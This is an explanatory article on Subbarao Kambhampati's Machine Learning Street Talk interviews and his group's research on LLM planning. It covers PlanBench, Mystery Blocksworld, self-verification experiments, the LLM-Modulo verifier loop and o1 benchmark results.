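# Tim Scarfe's interviews with Subbarao Kambhampati on whether large language models can plan

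## The podcast, its guest and the planning experiments of 2022 to mid-2024

Machine Learning Street Talk is a podcast on artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar appears regularly. The podcast began in April 2020 and was still releasing episodes in November 2026. Scarfe interviewed the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati in July 2024 and January 2025 about whether large language models (LLMs) can plan. In the July 2024 interview, Kambhampati said they cannot. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and answers a prompt by generating text; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

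Arizona State University's profile, *Subbarao Kambhampati*, describes a professor of computer science who works on planning and decision making, aimed at AI systems that work alongside people. The University of Maryland's page, *Subbarao Kambhampati*, lists a 1989 doctorate on reusing and modifying plans and his presidency of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2016 to 2018. He had thus worked on automated planning for more than thirty years before the planning experiments with language models began in 2022.

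### A planning problem

In this field "planning" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. The state is a list of facts that currently hold. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before anyone can perform it) and effects (facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false). Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, write the whole thing as a triple, ⟨D, I, G⟩: the domain D, which holds the possible facts and the actions, the initial state I and the goal G. If s is the set of facts true at the moment, an action a is available only when

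prec(a) ⊆ s,

and performing it produces the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies G. A plan that looks sensible but violates one precondition is wrong, and a short program can detect the error by stepping through the plan.

The standard toy example is Blocksworld, where a hand restacks blocks on a table one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing sits on top of it. Suppose block C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. To solve it, the hand moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

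This easy problem is called the Sussman anomaly. Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024) credits it to Gerald Sussman of MIT, who used it to show why planning takes more than completing subgoals one at a time. If the planner starts with "A on B", it takes C off A and puts A on B, but then it cannot put B on C without taking A off again. Starting with "B on C" is no better, because C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of the pile. The two subgoals interact, and the planner has to account for this before it moves anything.

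A variant of the problem requires building the same tower without moving C. No plan exists, because the goal needs A on top, and A lies under C and cannot be lifted until C moves. Recall is not enough for this variant because the familiar three-move answer, which very probably appears many times in the training data, begins by moving C. A system that reproduces what usually follows this kind of question will give that answer. To answer correctly, it must recognize that the added condition makes the problem unsolvable.

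Kambhampati offered this variant to the *New York Times* as a problem on which current LLMs failed. In 2024 a commenter on an internet forum replied that the sentence was needlessly hard to parse. The commenter laid out the same problem on separate lines and got a correct answer from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though less reliably from the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus also gave the right verdict on the original wording, but for the wrong reason. Its explanation was that putting B on C would require moving C, when B can go straight onto C and the obstacle is that A is under C. So the example did not show what Kambhampati wanted it to show, and the rebuttal is not much better, since "impossible" is easy to guess. Single puzzles are poor evidence either way, and a test with hundreds of new problems and automatic marking is better.

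### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

Kambhampati's group began building such a test, PlanBench, in the summer of 2022, when most claims about reasoning in LLMs were still anecdotal, as Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* One program generates random starting arrangements and goals in a formal planning language, and an ordinary planning program solves the ones that will serve as examples. Templates then turn everything into English. The LLM receives the rules, usually one solved example, and a new problem. Another program turns the LLM's answer back into formal actions, and a plan validator called VAL executes them one by one. If the conversion program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

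The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems. The whole benchmark has about 26,250 prompts covering eight kinds of task, including checking somebody else's plan and replanning after an unexpected event. VAL can pass a plan that contains unnecessary steps. In one sample that Valmeekam and colleagues print, it accepts a plan in which GPT-4 needlessly dismantles a second stack, taking six actions where four would do.

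A model could score well on Blocksworld because it has read a great deal about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld addresses this by changing only the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "on the table" becomes "planet" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". A harsher version uses random strings of letters and digits. Under the definition above, the preconditions and effects keep the same structure whatever the names are, so replacing the names in any plan for the original problem gives a plan for the renamed one. The change makes no difference to conventional planners. Drew McDermott introduced this renaming at the International Planning Competition in 1998 to catch planning programs that relied on hidden knowledge of the domain.

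In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on both. The figures are the number of problems solved out of 600.

| GPT-4, 2023 | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example with reasons for each step | 214 | 54 | not reported |

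That is about 35% on the ordinary problems and close to zero on the renamed ones. For comparison, the researchers gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them produced a valid plan.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that, among the newer models available by mid-2024, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the 600 ordinary problems without an example (59%) and GPT-4o solved 213. Both scored zero on the version with misleading words. When given an example on that version, the best of the five newer models, LLaMA-3 70B, solved 15. Reasoning models have since surpassed these results. At the time, though, the ordinary score had risen by 24 percentage points in a year and the score with misleading words had not moved, which is what one would expect if the newer models had learned from more text about blocks but had not become better planners.

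One objection to Mystery Blocksworld, raised in the same forum discussion, is that the renamed prompts are barely grammatical and the random-string version would be horrendous for a human reader too. Kambhampati (2024) gives a partial answer in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a set of lecture slides, which presents a study where five people each attempted one Mystery problem for $10, plus a $15 bonus if they succeeded. All five did. The sample was small, though, and the participants had time and a reason to keep checking, whereas GPT-4 had to answer in one go. An example with reasons also raised GPT-4's score on the misleading words from 26 to 54, so some of the failure may lie in keeping track of strangely worded rules and not in planning as such. Renaming shows convincingly that GPT-4 depended on familiar words, but it is less informative about which part of the task failed without them.

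Two further results bear on that, and neither involves odd vocabulary. Valmeekam and colleagues regraded GPT-4's ordinary Blocksworld plans under much more forgiving rules, which ignored all preconditions and all effects that make facts false. Roughly 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal, so those plans had not failed merely because of one illegal move. In one PlanBench task, GPT-4 was given a solved problem and then the same problem with its goal conditions listed in a different order. Copying the example would have earned full marks, but GPT-4 got 461 of 600.

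### Do worked examples carry over to larger problems?

Bad scores might be the fault of the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting adds worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, in the hope that the LLM will learn the procedure and apply it to new cases. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether LLMs do learn the procedure. A person who has learned how to build a tower of three blocks can also build one of twelve, though it takes longer, so the examples in the prompts used two or three blocks and the test problems used up to twenty.

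The researchers also varied how general the advice was. The most general prompt only added "let's think step by step". The second explained why each action in the example was legal, in a form that fits any planning problem. The third gave a method for solving any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers, which never takes more than twice as many steps as the shortest plan. The fourth covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, and the fifth covered only stacks in alphabetical order. The researchers then tried the first four prompts on 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.

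| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Reasons for each action, any domain | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Recipe for all of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Recipe for this kind of problem only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

(GPT-4's 3.8% looks strange beside its 35% on PlanBench. The likely reason is size: PlanBench problems have three to five blocks.)

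Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific of these prompts comes anywhere near the best result, but their own data do not quite support this. The prompt for all of Blocksworld raised GPT-4's accuracy from 4% to 51%, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrow one. Their finding about size is much better supported. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, and the benefit disappeared after a few extra blocks. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem.

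To check that the result was not specific to the blocks problems, the group scaled up three tasks from earlier chain-of-thought papers and ran them on GPT-4-Turbo. In one, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after each person on a list had or had not flipped it. Worked examples did help on longer versions of this task. Accuracy rose from 56%, hardly above chance, to 99%, and dropped below 90% only at 31 steps. In another task, joining the last letters of a list of words, accuracy rose from 10% to 51% overall, but the gain came from short lists and faded on long ones. Answers for long lists tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number, as if the model had learned only the general form of an answer.

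The third task, simplifying nested arithmetic with single digits, let the researchers check whether models fail on long problems because small errors accumulate. Only 118 one-step calculations can occur in the task, and all five models tested got every one right. The researchers infer that the models could execute the steps but had not learned the algorithm. That is probably too quick, since a model that gets 7 − 4 right on its own may still get it wrong in the middle of a long expression. But the test does rule out the simplest explanation, that the models could not do the individual calculations.

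### Can a model mark its own work?

Kambhampati disputes the idea that an LLM might correct a faulty plan by finding its mistakes and trying again. The idea draws on the fact that for many problems in computer science, such as sudoku, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. He says this applies to systems that actually search for and check answers. If an LLM instead does what he calls approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data, there is no reason to expect it to check plans any better than it produces them.

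Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 and 100 problems in each of four sets. In Game of 24, the task is to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it is to colour each point of a network so that no two linked points match. The other two sets were ordinary Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the self-criticism condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and judged it in a separate query. Any criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds or until GPT-4 declared the answer correct. In other conditions, the answers were judged by a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong answer. The verifier reported either just "wrong" or the first error it had found. Finally, the researchers dropped the feedback and asked the same question 15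 times, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one.

| Percentage solved | Single answer | Self-criticism | Verifier, "wrong" only | Verifier, first error named | 15 tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

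The paper's summary is that self-criticism makes performance collapse. It does for graph colouring, because GPT-4 would find a right answer, reject it and go on to a wrong one. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It also rejected 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans, and in Game of 24 it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and marked it wrong anyway. But falls from 5 to 3 and from 4 to 0 in a hundred problems are weak evidence of a collapse, and on ordinary Blocksworld self-criticism raised the score by 15 points. GPT-4 was a better judge there, rejecting 24 of 155 correct plans and accepting 64 of 345 bad ones. A fairer summary would be that GPT-4 was an unreliable judge, and how unreliable depended on the task.

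The sound verifier gave the best results in every row. Repeated tries explain part of this advantage. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a verifier that recognises the success lets you keep it. With p = 5% and k = 15, this is 54%. GPT-4's actual score on Game of 24 was 28%, presumably because some of the problems were beyond it however often it tried. Stechly and colleagues also claim that the number of guesses matters and the content of the feedback hardly does. That holds for three of the four rows. In Blocksworld, naming the first error raised GPT-4's score from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% for plain repetition, so there at least it used the content of the feedback. They recommend letting the LLM guess and an external program check the guesses, in line with the LLM-Modulo proposal that Kambhampati's group had already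 made.

### From these models to all models

Each of these experiments shows that a particular model, given a particular prompt, failed on a particular set of problems. That was enough evidence for someone deciding in 2024 whether to let GPT-4 schedule deliveries unsupervised. It cannot show that every later model will fail, and there were already signs that performance could improve. After Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, compared with six without the extra training. They call the effect limited. At Google DeepMind, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* that planning improved when they put many more examples in long prompts, and when they trained models on optimal plans.

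Kambhampati replied that more training on plans only turns planning into a memory task, and that better guesses are still guesses. This may be right, but if a higher score would not count as planning, then a low score was only ever part of the case that models cannot plan. That case has to depend on tests such as renaming and longer stacks, where memory should not help, and a different model may get different results on those tests. Later researchers have also been able to change how a single model answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tests models with their reasoning mode off and on, an option GPT-4 did not have. The general instructions are the same in both conditions, but the solved examples include written-out reasoning only when the mode is on.

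Yet the 2024 position paper has "LLMs Can't Plan" in its title, and Kambhampati and colleagues mean the "can't" literally, for any LLM that generates text piece by piece without outside help. A claim that strong needs an argument about how LLMs work, because scores from half a dozen models could not support it.

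## The July 2024 interview and the LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati made that argument to Scarfe in an episode that Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released on 29 July 2024. It runs for 1 hour 42 minutes and is the second of thirteen in a series on that year's International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, where Kambhampati's group published the position paper. In the podcast feed, MLST's *Prof. Subbarao Kambhampati* (2024) has the subtitle "LLMs don't reason, they memorize". The YouTube title is MLST's *CHATGPT DOESN'T REASON!* (2024), followed by "Top scientist bombshell" in brackets.

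The show notes are much milder. They call LLMs impressive and useful, especially for creative work, and locate the trouble in logical reasoning and in the lack of any guarantee that an answer is correct. One viewer commented that many people would take the YouTube title to mean that ChatGPT does not reason at all, when the defensible claim was that it does not reason very well. The title later became a question, in MLST's *Do you think that ChatGPT can reason?*

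The notes consist of timed chapters and a reading list. The chapters show the order of the argument, but the best written record of its content is Kambhampati's essay, slides and papers, most of which are on the list. The notes identify Scarfe as the interviewer but don't include his questions or views.

### N-grams and approximate retrieval

Kambhampati begins by calling LLMs "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the nth word of a text from the n − 1 words before it, by estimating

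P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Early versions looked back two or three words and could count how often each continuation occurred. Kambhampati describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model. Counting doesn't work at that length, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^14,097 sequences of 3,000 words, and hardly any of them occurs twice. The model instead has to compress its training text into some rule for guessing the next word.

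Kambhampati calls an LLM's output approximate retrieval. A database returns a stored record whole, while an LLM rebuilds something like the record word by word. This lets it write sentences that nobody has written before, but it can also garble a fact that appeared many times in its training data. On this view, creativity and hallucination are the same process, and the reader's needs determine whether the result is welcome.

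The n-gram label accurately describes the task LLMs train on, but it doesn't settle what kind of rule the training produces, which is the point in dispute. A program that had learned to add would also be good at predicting what follows "17 + 25 =".

Kambhampati and colleagues' second argument is about time. An LLM does roughly the same amount of computation for each word, however hard the question. If someone asks it whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, yes or no, it replies as promptly as it would to anything else. But no program can settle every such question, and a search for a proof may run forever, so the LLM must be guessing.

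The time argument works well against one-word answers. But if each word takes c steps of computation, an answer of T words takes about cT steps, and T can grow with the problem. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a mathematical result that transformers, the networks behind LLMs, can in principle do general reasoning if they write out intermediate steps. The post concedes that this result doesn't show whether training on text teaches them to do so. Kambhampati and colleagues reply only that step-by-step prompts change the original question. The time argument would also count against a person or a conventional planner with a deadline, since neither can settle every theorem. And a problem with four blocks may be small enough to solve with a fixed amount of computation.

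### Manhole covers, guidebooks and ciphers

"Why are manhole covers round?" was once a popular job interview question, and the first candidates to hear it had to think. Kambhampati remarks that a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied the question bank, and an LLM has been trained on all the question banks. A right answer looks the same whether it was reasoned out or remembered, so a useful test needs questions where memory does not help. The renamed blocks in PlanBench were an attempt to provide such questions. A viewer took the point further, recalling that as a calculus student they had memorized a standard proof without understanding it, so written-out reasoning can come from memory too.

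Fluent prose makes this harder to notice. LLMs learn what texts of a given kind look like, and a reader can judge style at a glance, but the correctness of a plan depends on facts outside the text. ThinkND's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, the announcement of a later Kambhampati talk, warns against mistaking impressive form for correct content. His essay gives the example of travel guidebooks, mostly extracted from LLMs, that buyers in 2023 found unusable. He also mentions wedding plans. An LLM can produce a sensible list (book a hall, hire a caterer, order flowers), but nobody executes the list as written, so errors such as the caterer arriving before the hall opens go unnoticed. He argues that many papers that credit LLMs with planning tested general recipes of this sort, or tasks whose steps do not interfere with one another.

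The interview then turns to what reasoning is. Logicians call everything that follows from a set of facts F its deductive closure, {φ : F ⊢ φ}. If Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Cy, then the closure includes the fact that Ann is older than Cy. A reasoner should be able to derive the third fact from the other two, whatever the names. But as Kambhampati (2024) points out in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, the web contains many consequences alongside the facts they follow from, so an LLM may retrieve the third fact without deriving it. A viewer who tried such chains with random strings as names reported that Claude managed them easily. The test was informal, but retrieval ought to fail on random names. The full closure is too high a standard, because it is infinite and no reasoner produces it. It is more useful to ask how long a chain a model can follow before making a mistake, which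 is a matter of degree.

Even success on new problems can mislead, as an example in the slides shows. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false in a way that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Random lists with few conditions per variable nearly always have a solution, and lists with many nearly never do, with an abrupt change in between. A learner that had seen a huge number of examples could therefore score well by dividing the number of conditions by the number of variables, without looking for a solution.

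The cipher test belongs here. A Caesar cipher moves each letter k places along the alphabet:

E_k(x) = (x + k) mod 26.

The version with k = 13, known as ROT13, is common on the internet, and the others are rare. Anyone who understands the rule can do them all. *The Fine Line Between Reasoning and Memorization in AI* (2024), a web summary dated the day after the episode, says that GPT-4 excelled at ROT13 but failed at other shifts. If the summary is right, GPT-4 had learned one familiar conversion and not the rule. Another viewer gave Claude a biography in three other shifts without saying which, and reported that it decoded the text perfectly each time, while ChatGPT made some errors. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports that even quick-answering models could read such a message in April 2026, but the test message used a shift of 13, which nobody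 had disputed that models could decode.

Kambhampati still thinks LLMs are useful for proposing ideas that something else then checks. He quotes the chemist Linus Pauling, who attributed his success to having many ideas and throwing away the bad ones. LLMs are very good at generating many ideas. Mathematicians, too, require a proof before they accept a conjecture, and the episode's reading list includes the Poincaré conjecture, which took about a century to prove.

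### Shapira's reply

Shapira (2024), in *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk*, spent three hours responding to the interview on Doom Debates, a podcast that aims to warn the public of extinction from AI. The reply, released on 28 November, follows the argument almost step by step, with eight minutes on the n-gram description, 10 on manhole covers, 26 on the contrast between reasoning and approximate retrieval, 17 on the cipher, 23 on creativity versus reasoning, and 28 on block stacking. A short chapter covers AI systems becoming more robust, and another chapter covers PlanBench and predictions.

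These notes list topics rather than Shapira's arguments, but they show what he and Kambhampati disagree about. Shapira introduces Kambhampati as a leading proponent of the view that LLMs can generate creative ideas but cannot truly reason. No chapter is about LLM-Modulo, and someone could reject everything Kambhampati says about n-grams and still want a program to check the plan.

### No guarantee, or no ability?

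Kambhampati makes two claims that are easily confused. The weaker claim is that nothing inside an LLM guarantees a correct plan. This follows from how an LLM produces text, and it would still be true if a model got 99 plans out of 100 right. It is also true of people, since 11 of the 50 volunteers in his group's study failed an ordinary Blocksworld problem. The stronger claim is that LLMs cannot plan at all, so any correct plan comes from retrieval or luck. A model could refute the stronger claim by solving renamed and longer problems.

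Kambhampati is not always careful about which one he means. He writes that nothing in his group's studies showed that GPT-4 was capable of generating executable plans autonomously, but GPT-4 had produced valid plans for about 210 of 600 problems. His claim is true only if "capable" means "reliable", or if a correct plan does not count until we know how the model arrived at it.

Low scores can also come from small errors that accumulate. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* relays a suggestion by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step would complete a 15-step plan only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). With a 1% error rate, it would succeed 86% of the time, so a modest improvement in the model would look like a new ability. This does not easily account for GPT-4's near-zero score on short renamed problems, which the post treats as the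 strongest evidence that larger models would not be enough. Even so, its author gave a 75% chance that LLMs would keep improving on block problems and visual puzzles as they grew. In a review 18 months after publication, the author wrote that essentially all the specific sceptical evidence had stopped holding for leading models within four months.

So the evidence available in mid-2024 fully supports the weaker claim. It supports the stronger claim only for GPT-4 and other models of that time, which mostly failed when the familiar words were removed.

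### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo needs only the weaker claim. Kambhampati and colleagues took the name from SAT modulo theories, a technique in which a general logic solver works together with specialised ones. The design is a loop:

1. The LLM reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translation modules, which can be LLMs themselves, put the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check correctness, such as preconditions, timing and the use of resources. Soft critics judge style and preferences.
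4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop stops and returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the criticism into a new prompt and the LLM proposes again, until a plan passes or the permitted rounds run out.

The criticism may be a bare "try again", the first error, a list of all the errors, or a suggested repair. The controller can also push the LLM towards a quite different plan, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same bad one. Plans that pass can later serve as training data, because the critics have already checked them.

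An LLM may act as a soft critic but never as a hard one. The slides report a test in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, watched videos of badly behaving robots. It caught 69% of the undesirable behaviour, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. That accuracy may be tolerable in a soft critic that judges behaviour, but not in a hard critic that checks preconditions.

People work only outside the loop. An expert helps build the critics' model once for each domain, and the user clarifies the request once for each problem. People are kept out of the loop partly because reading fifteen drafts would take too long, and partly because someone who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the LLM gives it has done the planning for it. The same problem arose with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face.

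Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. But such planners accept only problems that fit their formal language, whereas an LLM can generate a candidate plan for any problem, and engineers can add critics one at a time. The paper compares this approach to mission planning at NASA, where each reviewer certifies only that he or she has no objection from one point of view.

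### A three-day trip

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies the loop to travel requests, including one for a three-day trip with a $1,400 budget. Suppose, with invented prices, that the LLM first proposes flights for $620, a hotel for $540, and meals and tickets for $300, and schedules the same museum on Friday and Sunday. The total is $1,460, so the budget critic reports a $60 excess. Another critic rejects the repeated museum, and the controller returns both errors to the LLM.

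The second proposal has a $460 hotel and a park on Sunday. The total of $1,380 is within budget, but dinner is at a restaurant that does not appear in the data. The third proposal replaces it with a restaurant from the data at the same price. This plan passes every hard critic, so the loop stops. A soft critic may still flag Saturday as too crowded, but it cannot reject the plan.

If the park closes on Sundays but the data contain no opening hours, all the critics can accept a plan to visit on a Sunday, and the traveller will find the gate locked. The hard critics' approval guarantees only that the plan is valid in the model they use, which can be wrong or incomplete. Kambhampati and colleagues state the guarantee as correctness relative to the verifier's model.

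The translation step is another weak point. If the LLM drops a taxi fare while reformatting the plan, the critics approve a cheaper trip than the one the traveller will take. In the travel study, an LLM also listed the critics the task needed, with light human supervision, and wrote the code for some of them. This saves a lot of work, but someone has to check the critics.

### The two case studies

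The position paper's first case study uses the plan validator VAL as the critic. Within 15 rounds, the share of solved problems rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a standard test about delivering packages, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. VAL works equally well there, but it can only choose among the plans the LLM proposes, and few of those were good.

Atharva Gundawar led the second, on 180 requests from a larger travel benchmark. The prompts contained the flights, hotels and restaurants, so the LLM did not have to look anything up. Even so, the best earlier results were 4.4% for GPT-4-Turbo and under 1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With critics and at most ten rounds, Kambhampati and colleagues report about six times the baseline, a rise from 0.7% to only about 4%.

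The results improved with newer models. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, a follow-up from November 2024, reports that ten rounds raised GPT-4o's score by 15.56 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 20.56, or 28 and 37 more trips out of 180. In a comparison of prompting methods, chain of thought solved 2.2% of the requests, ReAct (which alternates written thoughts with actions) solved none, and LLM-Modulo solved 15%.

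The critics enforce the benchmark's own constraints, so a plan that satisfies them all should pass the benchmark. The score therefore measures how often the LLM finds an acceptable plan within ten attempts, and some of the gain over a single attempt must come from the extra tries. In that last comparison, 85% of the requests still ended without a valid plan, but a travel company would know which ones and could pass those customers to a human agent instead of sending them a bad itinerary.

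### What follows for agents

By 2024 developers were building agents, programs in which an LLM calls outside services such as search, email or payments. Kambhampati and colleagues think much of the enthusiasm for agents came from confusing acting with planning. An LLM can make valid calls to booking services and still fail to arrange a trip, for example by booking a non-refundable hotel before finding that every flight is full.

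This matters less in some environments. If an agent can get back from any state to where it started, it can keep trying until something works, and the paper notes that several reported successes of LLM agents come from simulated households where that is largely true. Payments and file deletions are harder to undo. Kambhampati compares letting LLMs make their own plans for calling outside services to leaving a gun lying around in a home with a toddler. On the scale for self-driving cars, he puts the agents of the time at level 2 or 3, where a person must still be ready to take over, not level 5, which is full autonomy.

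Trial and error does little harm in LLM-Modulo because a rejected plan is only text. If an agent has already sent a payment, the critic's objection comes too late. An agent can reasonably try actions that it can reverse, but irreversible actions have to be checked first. This holds for better models too, because even a high-scoring model doesn't guarantee correct plans, although the effort of checking would matter more with a very reliable planner.

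The hard part is building the verifier. Blocksworld has four actions and a page of rules, but nobody has a complete model of the effects an email might have in a large company. A simulator can take the verifier's place, but, as the paper acknowledges, someone has to write the simulator. Partial critics, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting files outside one folder, are more realistic, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. Both partial critics and full verifiers also take the goal as given, so even a sound verifier will pass a correct plan for a fraud unless one of its constraints rules the fraud out.

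## Reasoning models, the January 2025 interview and the evidence up to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, LLMs that learn to write long intermediate text before they answer. They learn this largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful output. Kambhampati's group tested both models on PlanBench within a week. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared them with earlier LLMs on the usual 600 Blocksworld problems. The figures are for prompts without a solved example, and the o1-mini score on random strings comes from the group's follow-up paper.

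| | Best earlier LLM | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 0.8% | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 0% | 3.5% | 37.3% |

The second and third rows matter most, because renaming was the group's test of whether a model depends on familiar words. The researchers generated new random strings, which could not have been in o1-preview's training data, and it still solved 224 problems. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into ordinary ones, GPT-4 reached only 10%, far below its score on the ordinary problems.

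The model o1-preview did worse on longer problems, solving 26 of 110 that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves each. Most of the 26 needed fewer than 28 moves. Some of the failures may be due to a limit on the model's intermediate text. The amount of text levelled off as problems grew, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the early version.

They also tested systematically whether a model notices that no plan exists, which Kambhampati's puzzle for the *New York Times* had tested once. They added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 problems. Of these, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and gave a full plan for the other 54. Earlier models had almost never called a problem impossible, so 27 was an improvement. But o1-preview also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible when they were written with random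 strings.

Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, the conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### A verifier around o1

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) then put o1-preview in the LLM-Modulo loop. They tested it on five hard sets of problems, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid in which a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. They allowed up to ten rounds, but stopped early if progress levelled off or the cost grew too high.

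| | o1-preview alone | Cost | In the loop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves | 23.65% | $52 | 98.2% | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | $43 | 43.6% | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | $27 | 94% | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | $68 | 65% | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | $131 | 15.5% | $535 |

The Blocksworld result took seven rounds, and extra tries alone can't explain it. Seven independent attempts at 23.65% each would give at most

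1 − (1 − 0.2365)⁷ ≈ 85%,

and less if some problems are harder than others. So o1-preview seems to have made real use of the verifier's criticism, which GPT-4 had done only on ordinary Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues are more cautious, since OpenAI hid the intermediate text and nobody outside could see how o1 handled the feedback.

The loop also lowered the cost of a correct Blocksworld plan from about $2.00 to $1.29, because it solved many more problems. In Sokoban, the cost rose from about $6 to $8.50. A cheaper model is sometimes the better choice for the loop. On a calendar-scheduling test, o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, with up to 50 rounds of checking, scored 97% for $2.48.

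### The January 2025 interview

Scarfe and Kambhampati discussed o1 in *Do o1 models search?* (2025), a 92-minute episode of Machine Learning Street Talk dated 23 January. Much of the first half is about how o1 might work. OpenAI had revealed little beyond the phrases "reinforcement learning" and "chain of thought", so Kambhampati based his guess on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players.

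AlphaGo chooses among legal moves, and the result of the game shows whether it chose well. After many games it can estimate how good a move is, and during play it also looks ahead before choosing. An appendix to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* suggests that o1 may do something similar with text. Each "move" would be a passage of reasoning, and success would be judged on a huge set of synthetic problems with known answers. Training would teach the model to estimate Q(s, a), the chance of ending with the right answer if it continues text s with passage a. When a user asks a question, o1 might also try several continuations before settling on one.

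Valmeekam and colleagues label all this as speculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, in the month of the interview, and it fits the first half of the guess. DeepSeek had the model write many attempts at each problem, checked the final answers with a program, and used reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. R1 fits the second half less well, because it writes one long text and then an answer, so any search it does happens within that text.

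In the show notes, Machine Learning Street Talk explains Kambhampati's phrase "fractal intelligence" to mean that models sometimes work brilliantly and sometimes fail unpredictably. The phrase presumably refers to a border between success and failure that stays jagged however closely you look. A person would regard arranging a meeting and arranging a trip as similar chores, for example, but in the o1 tests, o1-mini solved 94% of the calendar problems and 1% of the ten-city trips.

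This is why the interview distinguishes between AI that amplifies human intelligence and AI that decides on its own. Someone who uses o1 to draft a plan can throw away a bad draft, whereas an autonomous system acts on it. Even if each plan had a 97.8% chance of being correct, a system that needed 30 correct plans in a row would succeed only about half the time, and it would not detect which plan was wrong. Cost also matters in this comparison, because users paid for o1's hidden intermediate text without seeing it or controlling its length. The notes contrast OpenAI's reliance on a single model with hybrid systems, which they associate with Google. Kambhampati also proposes a hybrid system.

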